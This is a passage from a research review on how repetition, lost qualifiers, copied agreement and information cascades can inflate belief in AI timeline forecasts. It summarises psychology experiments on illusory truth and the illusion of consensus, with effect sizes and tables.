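People rarely repeat a forecast word for word, so the effect of rewording matters. Reworded statements raised belief at least as much as exact copies, and the difference was too uncertain to count as real. The evidence is thin, with only 16 effects, but it suggests that putting a claim into one's own words doesn't protect the next reader from the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues also looked at statements that carried a label or a qualifier, but that result belongs with the experiments on memory and retelling.

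The smaller effect for headlines is mildly reassuring, since many people outside the field see AI forecasts as headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more wary. They also point out that researchers choose trivia that is hard to judge but often choose headlines for other reasons, so the headlines may have been easier to judge.

The most encouraging figure is the effect of 0.10 for people who judged whether a statement was true when they first read it. Its confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so there may be no effect at all. *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) studied this in four experiments. Hassan and Barber report that people who acted as fact-checkers on first reading were less swayed by repetition later, at least when they knew enough to check. Forum readers who habitually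 ask whether a claim is right may get some of the same protection.

There are two reasons not to rely on this protection. According to Ye and colleagues, earlier experiments suggest that it wears off after about two days. People also seldom judge a claim mentioned in passing. The speaker in the invented example mentioned automated research by 2028 only while recommending what to fund. Listeners would probably consider the recommendation without judging whether the date was accurate, much like participants who rate how interesting a statement is. Repetition may therefore make a forecast more believable when it is a background assumption than when it is the subject of an argument.

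### Opinions and claims that people reject

Forecasts are partly matters of opinion, and Riesthuis and Woods tested whether repetition makes opinions seem truer. In one experiment, 185 people sorted statements into facts and opinions, then rated the truth of repeated and new statements on a seven-point scale. Some of the opinions were political, such as the view that the death penalty is among the best deterrents for violent crime. Repeated political opinions averaged 4.18 and new ones 4.14, a negligible difference. In the next experiment, 186 other people sorted the same statements by topic instead. Repeated political opinions then averaged 4.83 and new ones 4.71, a small but statistically significant difference.

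Riesthuis and Woods always repeated the same statements and used a different fixed set as the new ones, so a small gap between the two sets might come from the statements themselves. But both experiments used the same sets and the gap appeared in only one, which suggests that the sorting task made a difference. If so, a reader who sees a date and thinks "that is Kokotajlo's opinion" may be less swayed by repetition than one who classes it under "AI timelines". The usual shorthand, "AGI by 2030", doesn't present the date as anyone's opinion.

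Repetition also increases belief in claims from the opposing side of a dispute. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed claims, some typical of climate scientists and others of sceptics, to people who accept climate science. Fifteen minutes later, the participants rated these claims and new ones on a six-point scale. Sceptical claims averaged 2.88 when new and 3.37 when repeated among 47 people in the first experiment, and 3.18 and 3.78 among 110 people in the second.

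Even the 36 participants most alarmed about climate change rated repeated sceptical claims 3.50 on average, compared with 2.97 for new ones, a shift from mild disbelief to the exact middle of the scale. They were clearly not certain that the individual claims were false, however firm their general view. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's general view had changed. By analogy, someone with long AI timelines might find an argument for short ones more plausible on the second hearing without changing their median estimate.

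### Whether the ratings reflect real beliefs

Mikell and Powell tested whether a higher truth rating is only a passing impression or also affects what else a person thinks. They used pairs of statements in which a false premise implied something about the second statement. One premise was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which implies that it continued through both world wars. Participants read some of the premises, then rated the implied statements, which they had never seen.

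In Mikell and Powell's second experiment, with 286 people, reading a premise raised the truth ratings of statements it supported and lowered those of statements it contradicted. Familiarity can't easily explain the lower ratings, because it should only make a statement seem truer. The participants had apparently accepted some of the premises as information, although Mikell and Powell had told them that some of the statements were false. If forecasts work the same way, hearing "AGI by 2030" often enough could affect what people think about careers or government policy, even if no one mentions those subjects. Mikell and Powell acknowledge that some participants may instead have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to reason from the premises.

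Repetition also makes people surer of their answers. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, had 165 people judge statements laid out as Instagram posts. The odds of a participant calling a statement true were about seven times higher if the statement was repeated, and confidence in the answer rose by 1.3 points on a six-point scale. These effects are much larger than average in the literature, partly because Stump and colleagues chose statements that almost nobody could know and that had produced the effect before.

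This result complicates one of the tests that follow from the mathematical models. Confidence that rises without new evidence seemed to be a sign of double counting, but here it rose after a single repetition, with no apparent agreement between sources to count. If forecasters grow more confident without new evidence, researchers would still have to find out whether the forecasters had counted their colleagues' views more than once or had just become familiar with the claim.

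People may also forget that they learned a claim recently. In the four experiments of *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024), 773 participants said whether they had known various trivia statements before the study. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports that repetition made people more likely to think they had. A forecaster with the same illusion could honestly publish a date they got from someone else as their independent impression. The gap between their independent and final forecasts would then understate how much they had taken from other people.

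### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and three colleagues found that repetition raised people's truth ratings even for statements that contradicted things they knew. This challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer. Later experiments, some with children, had similar results.

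Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people answer. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and use the answer if they find it, so ease of reading matters only when the search fails. In the fluency-first model, people answer "true" straight away when a statement feels easy, and search their memory only when it doesn't. The fluency-first model fitted the answers better.

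*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reopened the dispute in December by showing a technical flaw in the knowledge-first model from the earlier comparison. The model's separate settings for ease and guessing produced the same pattern of answers, so no data could tell them apart. The model also assumed that people recognise a falsehood as readily as a truth, although spotting a falsehood takes the extra step of noticing the mismatch. After the researchers corrected the model, neither version performed clearly better than the other on seven existing datasets.

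A further experiment tested the two models against each other. Under the fluency-first model, repetition should increase belief in a blatant falsehood as much as in other statements, while under the knowledge-first model it should have very little effect on a blatant falsehood. Among 198 participants, repetition did increase belief in implausible falsehoods, but by less than half as much as it increased belief in true statements. The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well, and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

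In a second experiment, whose results were less clear, 126 students read either a useful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. The useful hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones, but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the results better than its rival, although neither fitted them fully. Overall, the newer evidence favours the view that knowledge offers some protection against repetition when people can recall a clear answer.

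AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so they have no correct date to recall when they read a forecast. On either model, a forecast is therefore the kind of statement that repetition can make more believable. Specialists may be able to recall other things, such as an objection they once found convincing or a probability they wrote down last year. These could plausibly reduce the effect of repetition somewhat, as knowing the answer does in the experiments, which would give forecasters a practical reason to keep records.

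### From trivia to contested forecasts

General intelligence doesn't seem to protect people much from the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect was about as strong in people of high cognitive ability, and persisted when people had an incentive to be accurate. But Henderson and colleagues note that most studies use trivia, and the participants are mostly students or members of the public. Because these participants have no stake in the statements and haven't argued about them before, their results are weak evidence about specialists who have debated a claim for years.

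Truth ratings also behave differently from probabilities. Someone could rate both "AGI will arrive before 2030" and "AGI will not arrive before 2030" as truer after reading each of them twice. A forecaster's probabilities for the two must add up to 100%, so one can rise only if the other falls. Repetition could therefore move a careful forecaster only if one side of the question was repeated more than the other. Short timelines probably are repeated more in many AI safety circles, but anybody who follows the debate also hears the case for long ones.

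For a similar reason, the effect may be smaller when every claim in circulation is familiar. In 361 of the 366 effects that Ye and colleagues analysed, the same people rated repeated and new statements, so the repeated ones could stand out as easier to process. In the other five, one group rated only repeated statements and another only new ones. The average effect in those five was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the effect is smaller under these conditions.

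The experiments are also short. Only 41 of the 366 effects come from tests more than a week after the first reading. These averaged 0.25, so the effect seems to last, but the results don't show what happens over years in which people also encounter new evidence and change their minds for good reasons.

The dose curve suggests that newcomers, journalists and grant-makers from other fields are most at risk of being swayed by repetition. They are on the steep early part of the curve, where a second encounter with a claim has the most effect. They are also less likely than specialists to have an objection or a recorded probability to weigh against it. A specialist who has heard "AGI by 2030" several hundred times is far along the flat part, where one more mention should add almost nothing.

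## Experiments on whether qualifiers survive memory and retelling

Most of the statements repeated in those experiments had no qualifiers. A careful forecast includes an "if" or a "probably". If readers remembered the qualifier along with the claim, repetition would make only the qualified version seem truer. The suspected pattern requires readers to end up believing the unqualified claim more.

*When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* (Stanley, Yang and Marsh, 2019) reports four studies of whether qualifiers survive in memory. Participants read statements with qualifiers such as "certain", "improbable" or "impossible", and two days later rated the truth of those statements and new ones. The first study used qualifiers with opposite meanings, and participants still rated the old statements as more likely to be true than the new ones.

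Participants who forgot which qualifier went with which statement might reasonably have guessed "certain" for some of them. In the other three studies, every qualifier cast doubt, so even participants who remembered only that the list was full of doubtful claims had a reason to rate all of them lower. Participants again rated those statements as truer than new ones.

Three follow-up studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. Stanley and colleagues attribute the effect to processing fluency. They argue that the earlier reading made the statements easier to read, and that this ease outweighed the qualifier.

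Even if a qualifier removed half of the gain from repetition, people would still rate the old statements as truer than new ones. To measure how much a qualifier removes, a study has to compare qualified statements with statements that people read without a qualifier.

### Qualifiers do work on first reading

Readers take words such as "believe" into account. Chuey, Luo and Markman, in *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers’ perceptions of objectivity*, showed adults headlines that presented information as somebody's belief, such as what tortoise breeders believe about the popularity of tortoises. Readers rated the information as less objective and less likely to be true, both on unfamiliar topics and on climate change, about which most people already have a view.

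Bare assertion has the opposite effect and makes statements more believable. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, one group rated the likelihood of various statements at 3.67 on average. Another group, who met the same statements for the first time as plain assertions, rated their believability at 4.09, about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Some of the gap may come from asking one group about likelihood and the other about believability, but people plausibly treat someone's assertion of a claim as a reason to believe it.

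A forecast that loses its "if", or the name of the person who made it, may therefore gain credibility before anyone repeats it.

### What the meta-analysis adds

The large meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues provides the missing comparison with unqualified statements. They sorted experiments by whether the first reading came with a cue about truth, such as a qualifier, a label or a later correction. *Supplementary Information to Systematic review and meta-Analysis of the Evidence*, by Ye, Attali and colleagues, reports the averages. A negative average means people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

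| Cue at or after the first reading | Average repetition effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Qualifier that affirms ("it is certain that") | 0.16 | −0.21 to 0.52 | 7 |
| Qualifier that casts doubt ("it is unlikely that") | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| Label marking the statement as false | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |
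| Source known to be unreliable | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Immediate correction | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
| Later correction | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |

On these figures, a qualifier that casts doubt cancels the effect of repetition but doesn't reverse it. The main article gives −0.57 for such qualifiers, which the supplement shows is the reduction compared with statements that carried no cue. Without that comparison, the figure looks like a strong reversal. The main article also lists seven effects for this figure, but the supplement lists ten, with seven being the number for affirming qualifiers.

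The average near zero may be compatible with the result from Stanley and colleagues, although their participants rated doubted statements as truer than new ones. The two results aren't independent, because Ye and colleagues included the Stanley paper in their analysis. They also corrected every average for publication bias, which lowers the one for all experiments by about 0.2, so a modest positive effect in the raw data could easily end up near zero. The confidence interval includes both a repetition effect two thirds as large as the one for unqualified statements and a small reversal.

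If people stored affirming qualifiers such as "it is certain that" and used them later, these qualifiers should raise belief well above that for a plain statement, yet average belief is lower. The interval is wide enough that this could be chance. Another possible explanation is that any comment on a statement's truth, in either direction, makes readers treat the statement as open to doubt, because people seldom call something certain unless somebody might question it. This would fit Stanley and colleagues' first study, where people believed statements with either kind of qualifier more than new ones.

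Corrections reduced belief in repeated falsehoods far more than qualifiers did. When experimenters told people after the reading phase which statements were false, people rated the repeated falsehoods as much less true than new statements. The difference between later corrections and doubtful qualifiers was statistically significant, though Ye and colleagues urge caution because both groups are small. Nobody can correct a forecast in this way until its date has passed. But a forecaster can reply to a shortened version of the claim with the missing condition, and the experiments suggest that this would help more than wording the original carefully.

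General warnings are less promising. Experiments that warned participants beforehand that some statements might be false had an average effect of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for experiments without such a warning, but the difference disappeared once Ye and colleagues allowed for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final ratings also made no difference (0.38 with, 0.37 without). Some individual experiments have found that warnings help, so the question remains open. But a disclaimer at the top of a long scenario that it is only one of many possible futures is more like a general warning than a correction of a particular claim.

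### Asking instead of asserting

A question asserts nothing, so it should be a stronger safeguard than "improbable". Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *“Questioning” the truth effect*, compared statements that few people could judge, such as that Bolivia has the world's largest lithium deposits, with the same statements phrased as questions. Participants saw 20 sentences for a few seconds each, then rated those and 20 new ones from 1 (completely false) to 6 (completely true) in the same session.

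In the first experiment, half of the participants saw only statements and half saw only questions, both at first and when rating them. This left open whether the question form made the sentences less believable or just awkward to rate, so the second experiment added a group who read questions at first but rated ordinary statements. In the third, everyone saw a mixture of statements and questions.

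| Experiment | People | Repetition effect for statements (*d*) | Repetition effect for questions (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 325 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 235 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

*d* is the average gap between a person's ratings of repeated and new sentences, divided by how much that gap varies from person to person. It isn't comparable with the meta-analysis's *g*. Mattavelli and colleagues used a different formula for the third experiment and got 0.31 and 0.16. The table shows those values converted to match the other two rows.

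Sentences first read as questions showed a little under a third of the repetition effect found for statements in the first two experiments, and about half in the third. The effect of 0.24 for questions in the first experiment could have been chance, but the larger second and third experiments confirmed that some effect remains. In the second, the effect depended on the form in which people first read the sentence, and whether they later rated a question or a statement made no significant difference.

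This last result is the most useful one for forecasts. Someone who first reads about automated AI research as a question on a forecasting site, and later hears a speaker assert it, resembles the participants who read questions and then rated statements. The experiment suggests that the earlier encounter will sway this person less than it would have if they had first read the idea as a claim. The protection was weaker in the third experiment, which mixed questions and statements, so forum readers, who also see a mixture, may be protected less. But the third experiment differed in other ways too, including longer reading times, so the mixture may not be the reason.

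In the third experiment, repetition also made people more confident in their ratings, but the effect was again smaller for questions. Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question prompts people to think of alternatives. For example, someone who reads "Are the largest deposits in Bolivia?" may consider Australia.

Two earlier experiments by Calvillo and Harris, which Mattavelli and colleagues describe, found no repetition effect for headlines worded as questions. Their participants knew something about the topics, so they could work out an answer when a question prompted them to. AI timelines have no such answer yet, so the smaller reduction in the effect that Mattavelli and colleagues found is the better guide.

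### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different baselines. Stanley and colleagues showed that people still rate doubted statements as truer than new ones. The question experiments found the same for questioned sentences, but also found that repetition raised their ratings much less than those of asserted sentences. A qualifier may well reduce the effect of repetition without eliminating it.

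Delay could explain some of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Mattavelli and colleagues tested people within minutes, while Stanley and colleagues waited two days. Judging a statement's truth on first reading seems to protect against the illusory truth effect for about that long. Mattavelli and colleagues raise the possibility that the effect of questions fades in the same way, and cite Pandelaere and Dewitte (2006), who found that people misremembered questions as statements.

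However, *EASP Pre-registered Grant Report by Emma Henderson and Team* describes a study in which the effect of repetition shrank over time. In the study, 608 people sorted trivia statements by topic and then rated their truth immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. If forgetting where a statement came from made it believable, the effect should have grown. Any harm from delay would therefore have to come from the qualifier losing its force faster than repetition does. Researchers could test this by giving people the same doubted statements and asking some to rate them immediately and others two days later.

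Stanley and colleagues' follow-up studies count against the explanation that people simply forget the qualifier. If the effect doesn't depend on memory, people who could recall "improbable" when asked must often fail to use it when they judge the statement. Ye and colleagues report a similar pattern for initial truth judgements. The benefit of making them fades even after researchers account for how well people remember the statements. Asking forum readers whether they remember the condition attached to an AI forecast would therefore not be a sufficient test, because they might remember it and still plan as if it were met.

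The form of the sentence also matters. Unlike a question, "It is improbable that the deposits are in Bolivia" contains a complete statement that a reader can take away. Yet fluency alone can't explain why repetition increases belief. In the first two experiments by Mattavelli and colleagues, people rated repeated sentences between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds faster than new ones, and this gain in speed did not differ significantly between questions and statements. If ease of reading led directly to belief, questions should have gained as much as statements. People apparently felt the same ease but drew a weaker conclusion from it when reading questions, perhaps because people mostly assert true things but are not especially likely to ask about them.

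### From "improbable" to "if"

The qualifiers in these experiments were probability words and question marks, so applying the results to conditional claims takes some extrapolation. Unlike "It is improbable that AI research will be automated by 2028", the conditional "If AI research is automated by 2028, fund security" doesn't state how likely automation is. It only connects automation to a recommendation, and the reader has to suppose that automation has happened to consider the advice.

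Repeating a conditional could therefore affect belief in the condition, the consequence or the link between them. Stronger belief in the link would be harmless, or at least no worse than for any other repeated statement. The suspected pattern requires stronger belief in the condition, and theories differ on whether repetition should produce it. If belief depends on ease of reading, repeating the conditional should increase belief in the bare prediction, because the words "AI research automated by 2028" become easier to take in. If people also consider what kind of sentence they are reading, an "if" clause should work more like a question, because neither asserts its content. That would suggest an increase in belief, but a much smaller one than for a flat prediction.

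An experiment could settle this fairly easily. Participants would read conditionals with unfamiliar content, and two days later rate the condition, the consequence and the whole sentence, along with new statements of each kind. Another group would first read the condition as a flat assertion. Participants could also rate statements that conflict with the condition, such as one putting automation after 2035, as Mikell and Powell did with their false premises. If people who had read "if automation comes by 2028" became more doubtful of the later date, they would have begun to believe the condition, not just found its wording familiar.

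The effect is probably modest in any case. Suppose that an "if" protects as well as a doubtful qualifier does, and that the true effect is at the top of the confidence interval, 0.29. That is about four percentage points, using the same conversion as for the average effect of repetition. Dropping the "if" makes a difference of 49 points in the worked example of a lost condition. Readers who always see the full conditional are therefore in little danger from repetition alone, and the greater danger is that somebody passes on a version without the "if".

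### What happens when people pass a message on

Psychologists study retelling with diffusion chains, in which one person receives the original information and passes it to a second, who passes it to a third, and so on. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier used chains of ten people in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), starting with information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent.

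The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on, and chains that had started with the same information became increasingly different. People passed on their sense of how dangerous the substance was more accurately than the facts. Participants changed the message to fit what they already thought, and the changed message then influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of this process, small initial leanings tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

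If forecasts behave similarly, the qualifiers people drop will depend partly on what they already believe. A group that already expects AGI soon would tend to remember "2028" and forget the "if". A sceptical group might remember the "if", or only that somebody had made another speculative prediction. If both groups lost the same qualifiers at the same rate, that would suggest people drop them for brevity, since a condition is often the easiest part of a sentence to cut.

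Even if each restatement is unlikely to drop a qualifier, the risk adds up along a chain unless someone goes back to the source and restores it. The table shows the chance that the "if" survives, for different chances that any one restatement keeps it.

| Each restatement keeps the "if" | After one | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 51% | 33% |
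| 50% of the time | 50% | 13% | 3% |

People in a diffusion chain hear only from the person before them, but forum writers can follow a link to the original post and copy its wording. Suppose that five writers each have an 80% chance of keeping the "if" in a claim when their source includes it. If all five work from the original, the chance that they all drop it is about 0.03%. If each works only from the previous writer's version, the chance is 20%, because once the first writer drops the "if", the others never see it. A grant-maker who finds five unconditional versions and assumes that all five writers read the original would conclude that it almost certainly had no condition, when the first writer may have dropped it and the others repeated the omission.

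## Experiments on copied agreement and on following others

A grant-maker who finds the same claim in five places still has to judge how many people believe it. Familiarity is a poor guide, because a claim can become familiar when many people each make it once or when one person repeats it many times.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested whether people distinguish these two cases. In one study, 177 students read comments from an invented focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some students read one comment in favour, from a homeowner called Jim. Others read three, either all from Jim or from three different homeowners. They then estimated how many of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three from Jim and 72% after three from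 different people.

Most of the students kept track of who was speaking. The result was the same when Weaver and colleagues excluded the 40 who gave the wrong number of speakers.

Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues found that one person speaking three times had on average 90% of the influence of three people speaking once. That figure seems to compare whole estimates, which overstates the single speaker's influence. In the New Jersey study, the estimate after one comment from Jim was already 79% of the estimate after comments from three people. If one counts only the increase over the one-comment estimate, Jim's repetition had about 60% of the effect of three separate people (9 percentage points compared with 15).

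The students may have reasoned that Jim kept repeating himself because he knew his neighbours agreed. To rule this out, Weaver and colleagues showed 305 other students an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Half saw the email printed three times, as if the email software had duplicated it. They estimated that 44% of the party shared the writer's view, while those who saw it once estimated 38%. The gap remained among the 271 students who knew they had read identical copies from one person. A software error is not evidence that a view is popular, so familiarity is the likelier explanation.

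Knowing a group's position helps people avoid mistaking one member's repetition for wider support, but perhaps not for long. When one member of the Belgian party argued three times for a more moderate line on abortion, students' estimates of support for it rose from 43% to 63%. Repetition made no significant difference when the speaker was a US Republican, whose party's position the students knew. In the last study, Princeton students read arguments for opening professional schools, which they knew most of their fellow students opposed. One student's repeated arguments didn't raise their estimates of support if they answered immediately, but raised them from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale if they first spent five minutes reading an unrelated article.

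Newcomers to AI safety are in much the same position as the students who read about the Belgian party. If a few prolific writers keep saying "AGI by 2030", newcomers may overestimate how many people agree, even if they could name every writer. But they may not hold that view themselves. Weaver and colleagues describe an experiment by Harkins and Petty (1981) in which three arguments from one student persuaded people no more than one argument did.

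### Four articles that cite one expert

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether copied agreement also persuades people. Its five experiments, with 240 people in each, compared several reports from a single source with the same number of independent reports. The researchers had in mind a real case from an earlier study, in which more than 80% of the climate-denying blogs relied on one self-declared expert on polar bears.

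In the basic version, everyone read one article predicting that Japan's economy would not continue to improve. A comparison group also read one article predicting that it would. The other two groups instead read four optimistic articles, which cited four different experts in one group and the same expert in the other. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve. The table shows how much higher these two groups' ratings were than the comparison group's.

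| Topic and set-up | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, news articles | +15 | +13 |
| Swedish tax policy, student essays | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, people identified the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, only people who had called separate sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Bear at a local school, news articles | +23 | +4 |

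In the first four experiments, the difference between one source and four was not statistically significant. The student essays are especially informative because the students had no expertise to check their sources and all the optimistic essays contained the same six facts. The extra essays therefore added almost nothing to the first, yet they raised agreement by 11 points. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants had said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable, but even they gave the single source much of the credit they gave separate sources.

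Yousif and colleagues concluded that people were equally confident in both cases, which slightly overstates their results. Confidence was higher with separate sources in every row. In the fourth, the gap was six points, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. In the third, the difference was significant once Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. People probably discount copies slightly, but by far less than they should.

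Participants changed their minds less than the listener in the mathematical models, who multiplies the odds at every report and soon becomes certain. In the first experiment, four articles citing one expert raised average agreement from about 57 to about 70. Treating these ratings as probabilities, which is only roughly right, gives the three extra articles a combined likelihood ratio of less than 2. Three extra independent experts had hardly more effect. Participants may therefore have given too little weight to independent agreement as well as too much to copied agreement.

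The bear experiment shows that people can discount copies almost fully. Four articles that all relied on one student's account of a bear sighting were barely more convincing than one such article. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest where nobody can observe the answer directly. In this respect, AI timelines are much more like economic forecasts than bear sightings.

### When people notice the copying

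Trusting four articles that cite one expert is excusable, because the journalists may each have looked for the best person to ask and chosen the same one. Four people who cite different experts may have relied on the same data, so their agreement may be less independent than it looks.

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) removed much of this ambiguity in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022) describes the set-up, in which participants read tweets predicting the winner of an invented election. Four tweets favoured one candidate, citing either the same polling company or four different ones, and a fifth opposed the prediction. Four polls persuaded people more than one poll cited four times. Connor Desai explained in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*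 that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions.

An election poll is an unusually easy case, because everyone knows what data a pollster collects and how it bears on the question. Alister and colleagues tested twelve claims for which this is less obvious, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. In their first two experiments, people moved toward the view in the tweets by about the same amount whether the tweets all relied on one source or on four. The independence of the sources seemed to matter only in the third experiment, where the people tweeting made it clear that the source had changed their minds, with wording such as "Having read about this study".

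The evidence for even this result is weak. A statistical model that took independence into account predicted the ratings only marginally better than one that ignored it. When the tweets opposed a claim, people also moved further in response to the single source, the opposite of what they would do if they valued independence. But Alister and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People often share a link because it supports what they already thought, so readers may ignore the link and count the opinion of the person who shared it as evidence. Few readers could tell whether somebody who posts "AGI by 2030" above a link to *AI 2027* has held that view for years or has just adopted it.

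Explicit statements about shared origins seem to work better. Alister and colleagues cite another experiment by Harkins and Petty, from 1987, in which people who learned that several speakers had sat on the same committee gave them no more weight than a single source.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 US adults each judged 60 claims after reading posts that disagreed, agreed independently or agreed on the basis of shared sources. Almost everyone moved toward the consensus. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of them consistently found independent agreement more convincing than agreement based on shared sources. In a community, therefore, only a minority of members may check where agreement comes from.

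Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used too few supporting reports, since most had only three or four. They showed people posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one expert in favour and one against. Participants then saw three batches of three posts in favour, bringing the total to ten favourable posts from ten news outlets. These posts cited ten different experts for some participants and the same expert for others.

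Confidence rose about equally in both groups after the first batch. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who kept seeing the same one. This experiment had 132 participants, and a second experiment with 146 others found the same pattern when most of the posts opposed the crops. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded a few people who misremembered how many experts they had seen, so the results describe readers who noticed the repetition. Both experiments covered the same topic, on which few people have strong views.

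The finding shows that the illusion has a limit. Confidence based on the single expert stopped growing but didn't fall, so people still counted the first few copies as extra evidence. Most of the harm from double counting may therefore happen early, before readers have seen enough to notice a pattern.

### Repetition without a count of sources

*Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) tested a situation closer to scrolling through a forum. The 229 participants saw 72 posts, each with a news headline and a photograph of the person who had shared it. Twelve headlines appeared three times with the same person, and twelve appeared three times with different people, in mixed order. The participants then rated how true these headlines and twelve new ones seemed, without seeing who had shared them.

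On a scale from 1 to 6, belief ratings averaged 3.66 for new headlines, 3.81 for headlines from one person and 3.79 for headlines from three people. Three people posting identical words may not have looked independent, so another 227 participants saw each of the three people word the story differently. The averages were then 3.64 for new headlines, 3.81 for one person and 3.82 for three. Repetition raised belief a little, but the number of people repeating a headline made no detectable difference.

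Participants remembered the sources poorly, although the instructions told them to pay attention to who shared each headline. In the second of these experiments, they recalled an average of 1.84 people for headlines that one person had shared and 2.11 for those that three had shared. They also estimated that 60% of social media users would believe a repeated headline, whether one person or three had shared it, compared with 56% for a new one. This matches what Weaver and colleagues found, with repetition making a claim seem both truer and more popular.

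Poor memory may not be the whole explanation. Pillai and Fazio also found no effect of the number of sources on belief among the third of participants who best remembered the difference between one source and three. Only 11.5% of participants mentioned accuracy or belief when explaining why people had shared the headlines. If sharing a story isn't a sign of believing it, three people sharing it is little more evidence than one. The headlines were also all true, so participants weren't necessarily wrong to become more confident in them.

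These results conflict less than they seem to. In the headline experiments and the early part of the crop experiments, three reports from one source had about as much effect as three from different sources. A difference appeared in the crop experiments when people saw many posts on one subject, in quick succession, with the expert's name in each. The polling experiment also put the reports side by side and made it obvious why separate sources mattered. Readers of scattered headlines had to remember a separate count for each story, and apparently relied on familiarity instead.

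How someone encounters AI forecasts may therefore matter more than how clever or careful they are. A grant-maker who lays out ten applications in one afternoon has a fair chance of noticing that all ten cite the same scenario, but would probably miss the shared source if the scenario's date came up in a podcast, a talk and several forum posts over six months. No experiment here tested AI forecasts or people who study them, but the result suggests that keeping a list of sources in one place would help more than a general resolution to be sceptical.

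### Guessing which urn the balls came from

Participants in the consensus experiments had little evidence of their own about Swedish taxes or modified crops. In an information cascade, people do have private evidence but set it aside to follow others. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, created this situation with two urns. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of the urns and publicly guessed which urn it came from. Participants guessed in turn, knowing the earlier guesses but not which balls the others had seen, and earned money for a correct guess.

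Suppose urn A holds two light balls and one dark one, and urn B holds two dark balls and one light one. People take turns drawing from one of the urns, which is equally likely to be A or B, and put each ball back after looking at it. The first person draws a light ball, which makes the odds 2:1 for urn A, and says "A". The second also draws a light ball, reaches 4:1 and says "A". The third draws a dark ball, which halves the odds to 2:1. Urn A is still the better guess, so the third person should say "A" despite having seen evidence for B, and a cascade begins. If the urn is really B, the first two balls will both be light one time in nine, and everyone will guess wrong.

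Anderson and Holt found that rational cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses gave people a reason to follow. This confirmed that such cascades can form among real people, at least when they know exactly how good everyone's evidence is.

However, a long run of identical guesses can exaggerate how much people follow one another. Anyone who draws a light ball after two guesses of "A" would guess "A" anyway. The informative guesses come from people who draw a dark ball, because they have to choose between their own evidence and the earlier guesses. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments to study this choice.

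When the better choice was to follow others against their own evidence, people failed to do so more than half the time. The average participant switched only when the odds that their own evidence was misleading passed 2:1, although a rational person would switch as soon as they passed 1:1. In an earlier version of the analysis, Weizsäcker calculated that people earned 53% of the possible payoffs in these situations, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random.

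The exact figures are open to dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the participants' evidence, although the experimenters had set it themselves and told everyone what it was. Using estimates in place of the known values could make rational participants look irrational. The 2:1 threshold therefore suggests that people lean toward their own evidence, but it doesn't measure precisely how far.

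The threshold may also help reconcile the pooled result with Anderson and Holt's cascades. In the example with two light balls, the third person faces odds of exactly 2:1 against their own evidence, the point at which the average participant would be undecided. Small differences in how people reason, or in how much they trust the earlier guessers, could then produce many cascades or few.

### Why reluctance to follow helps the group

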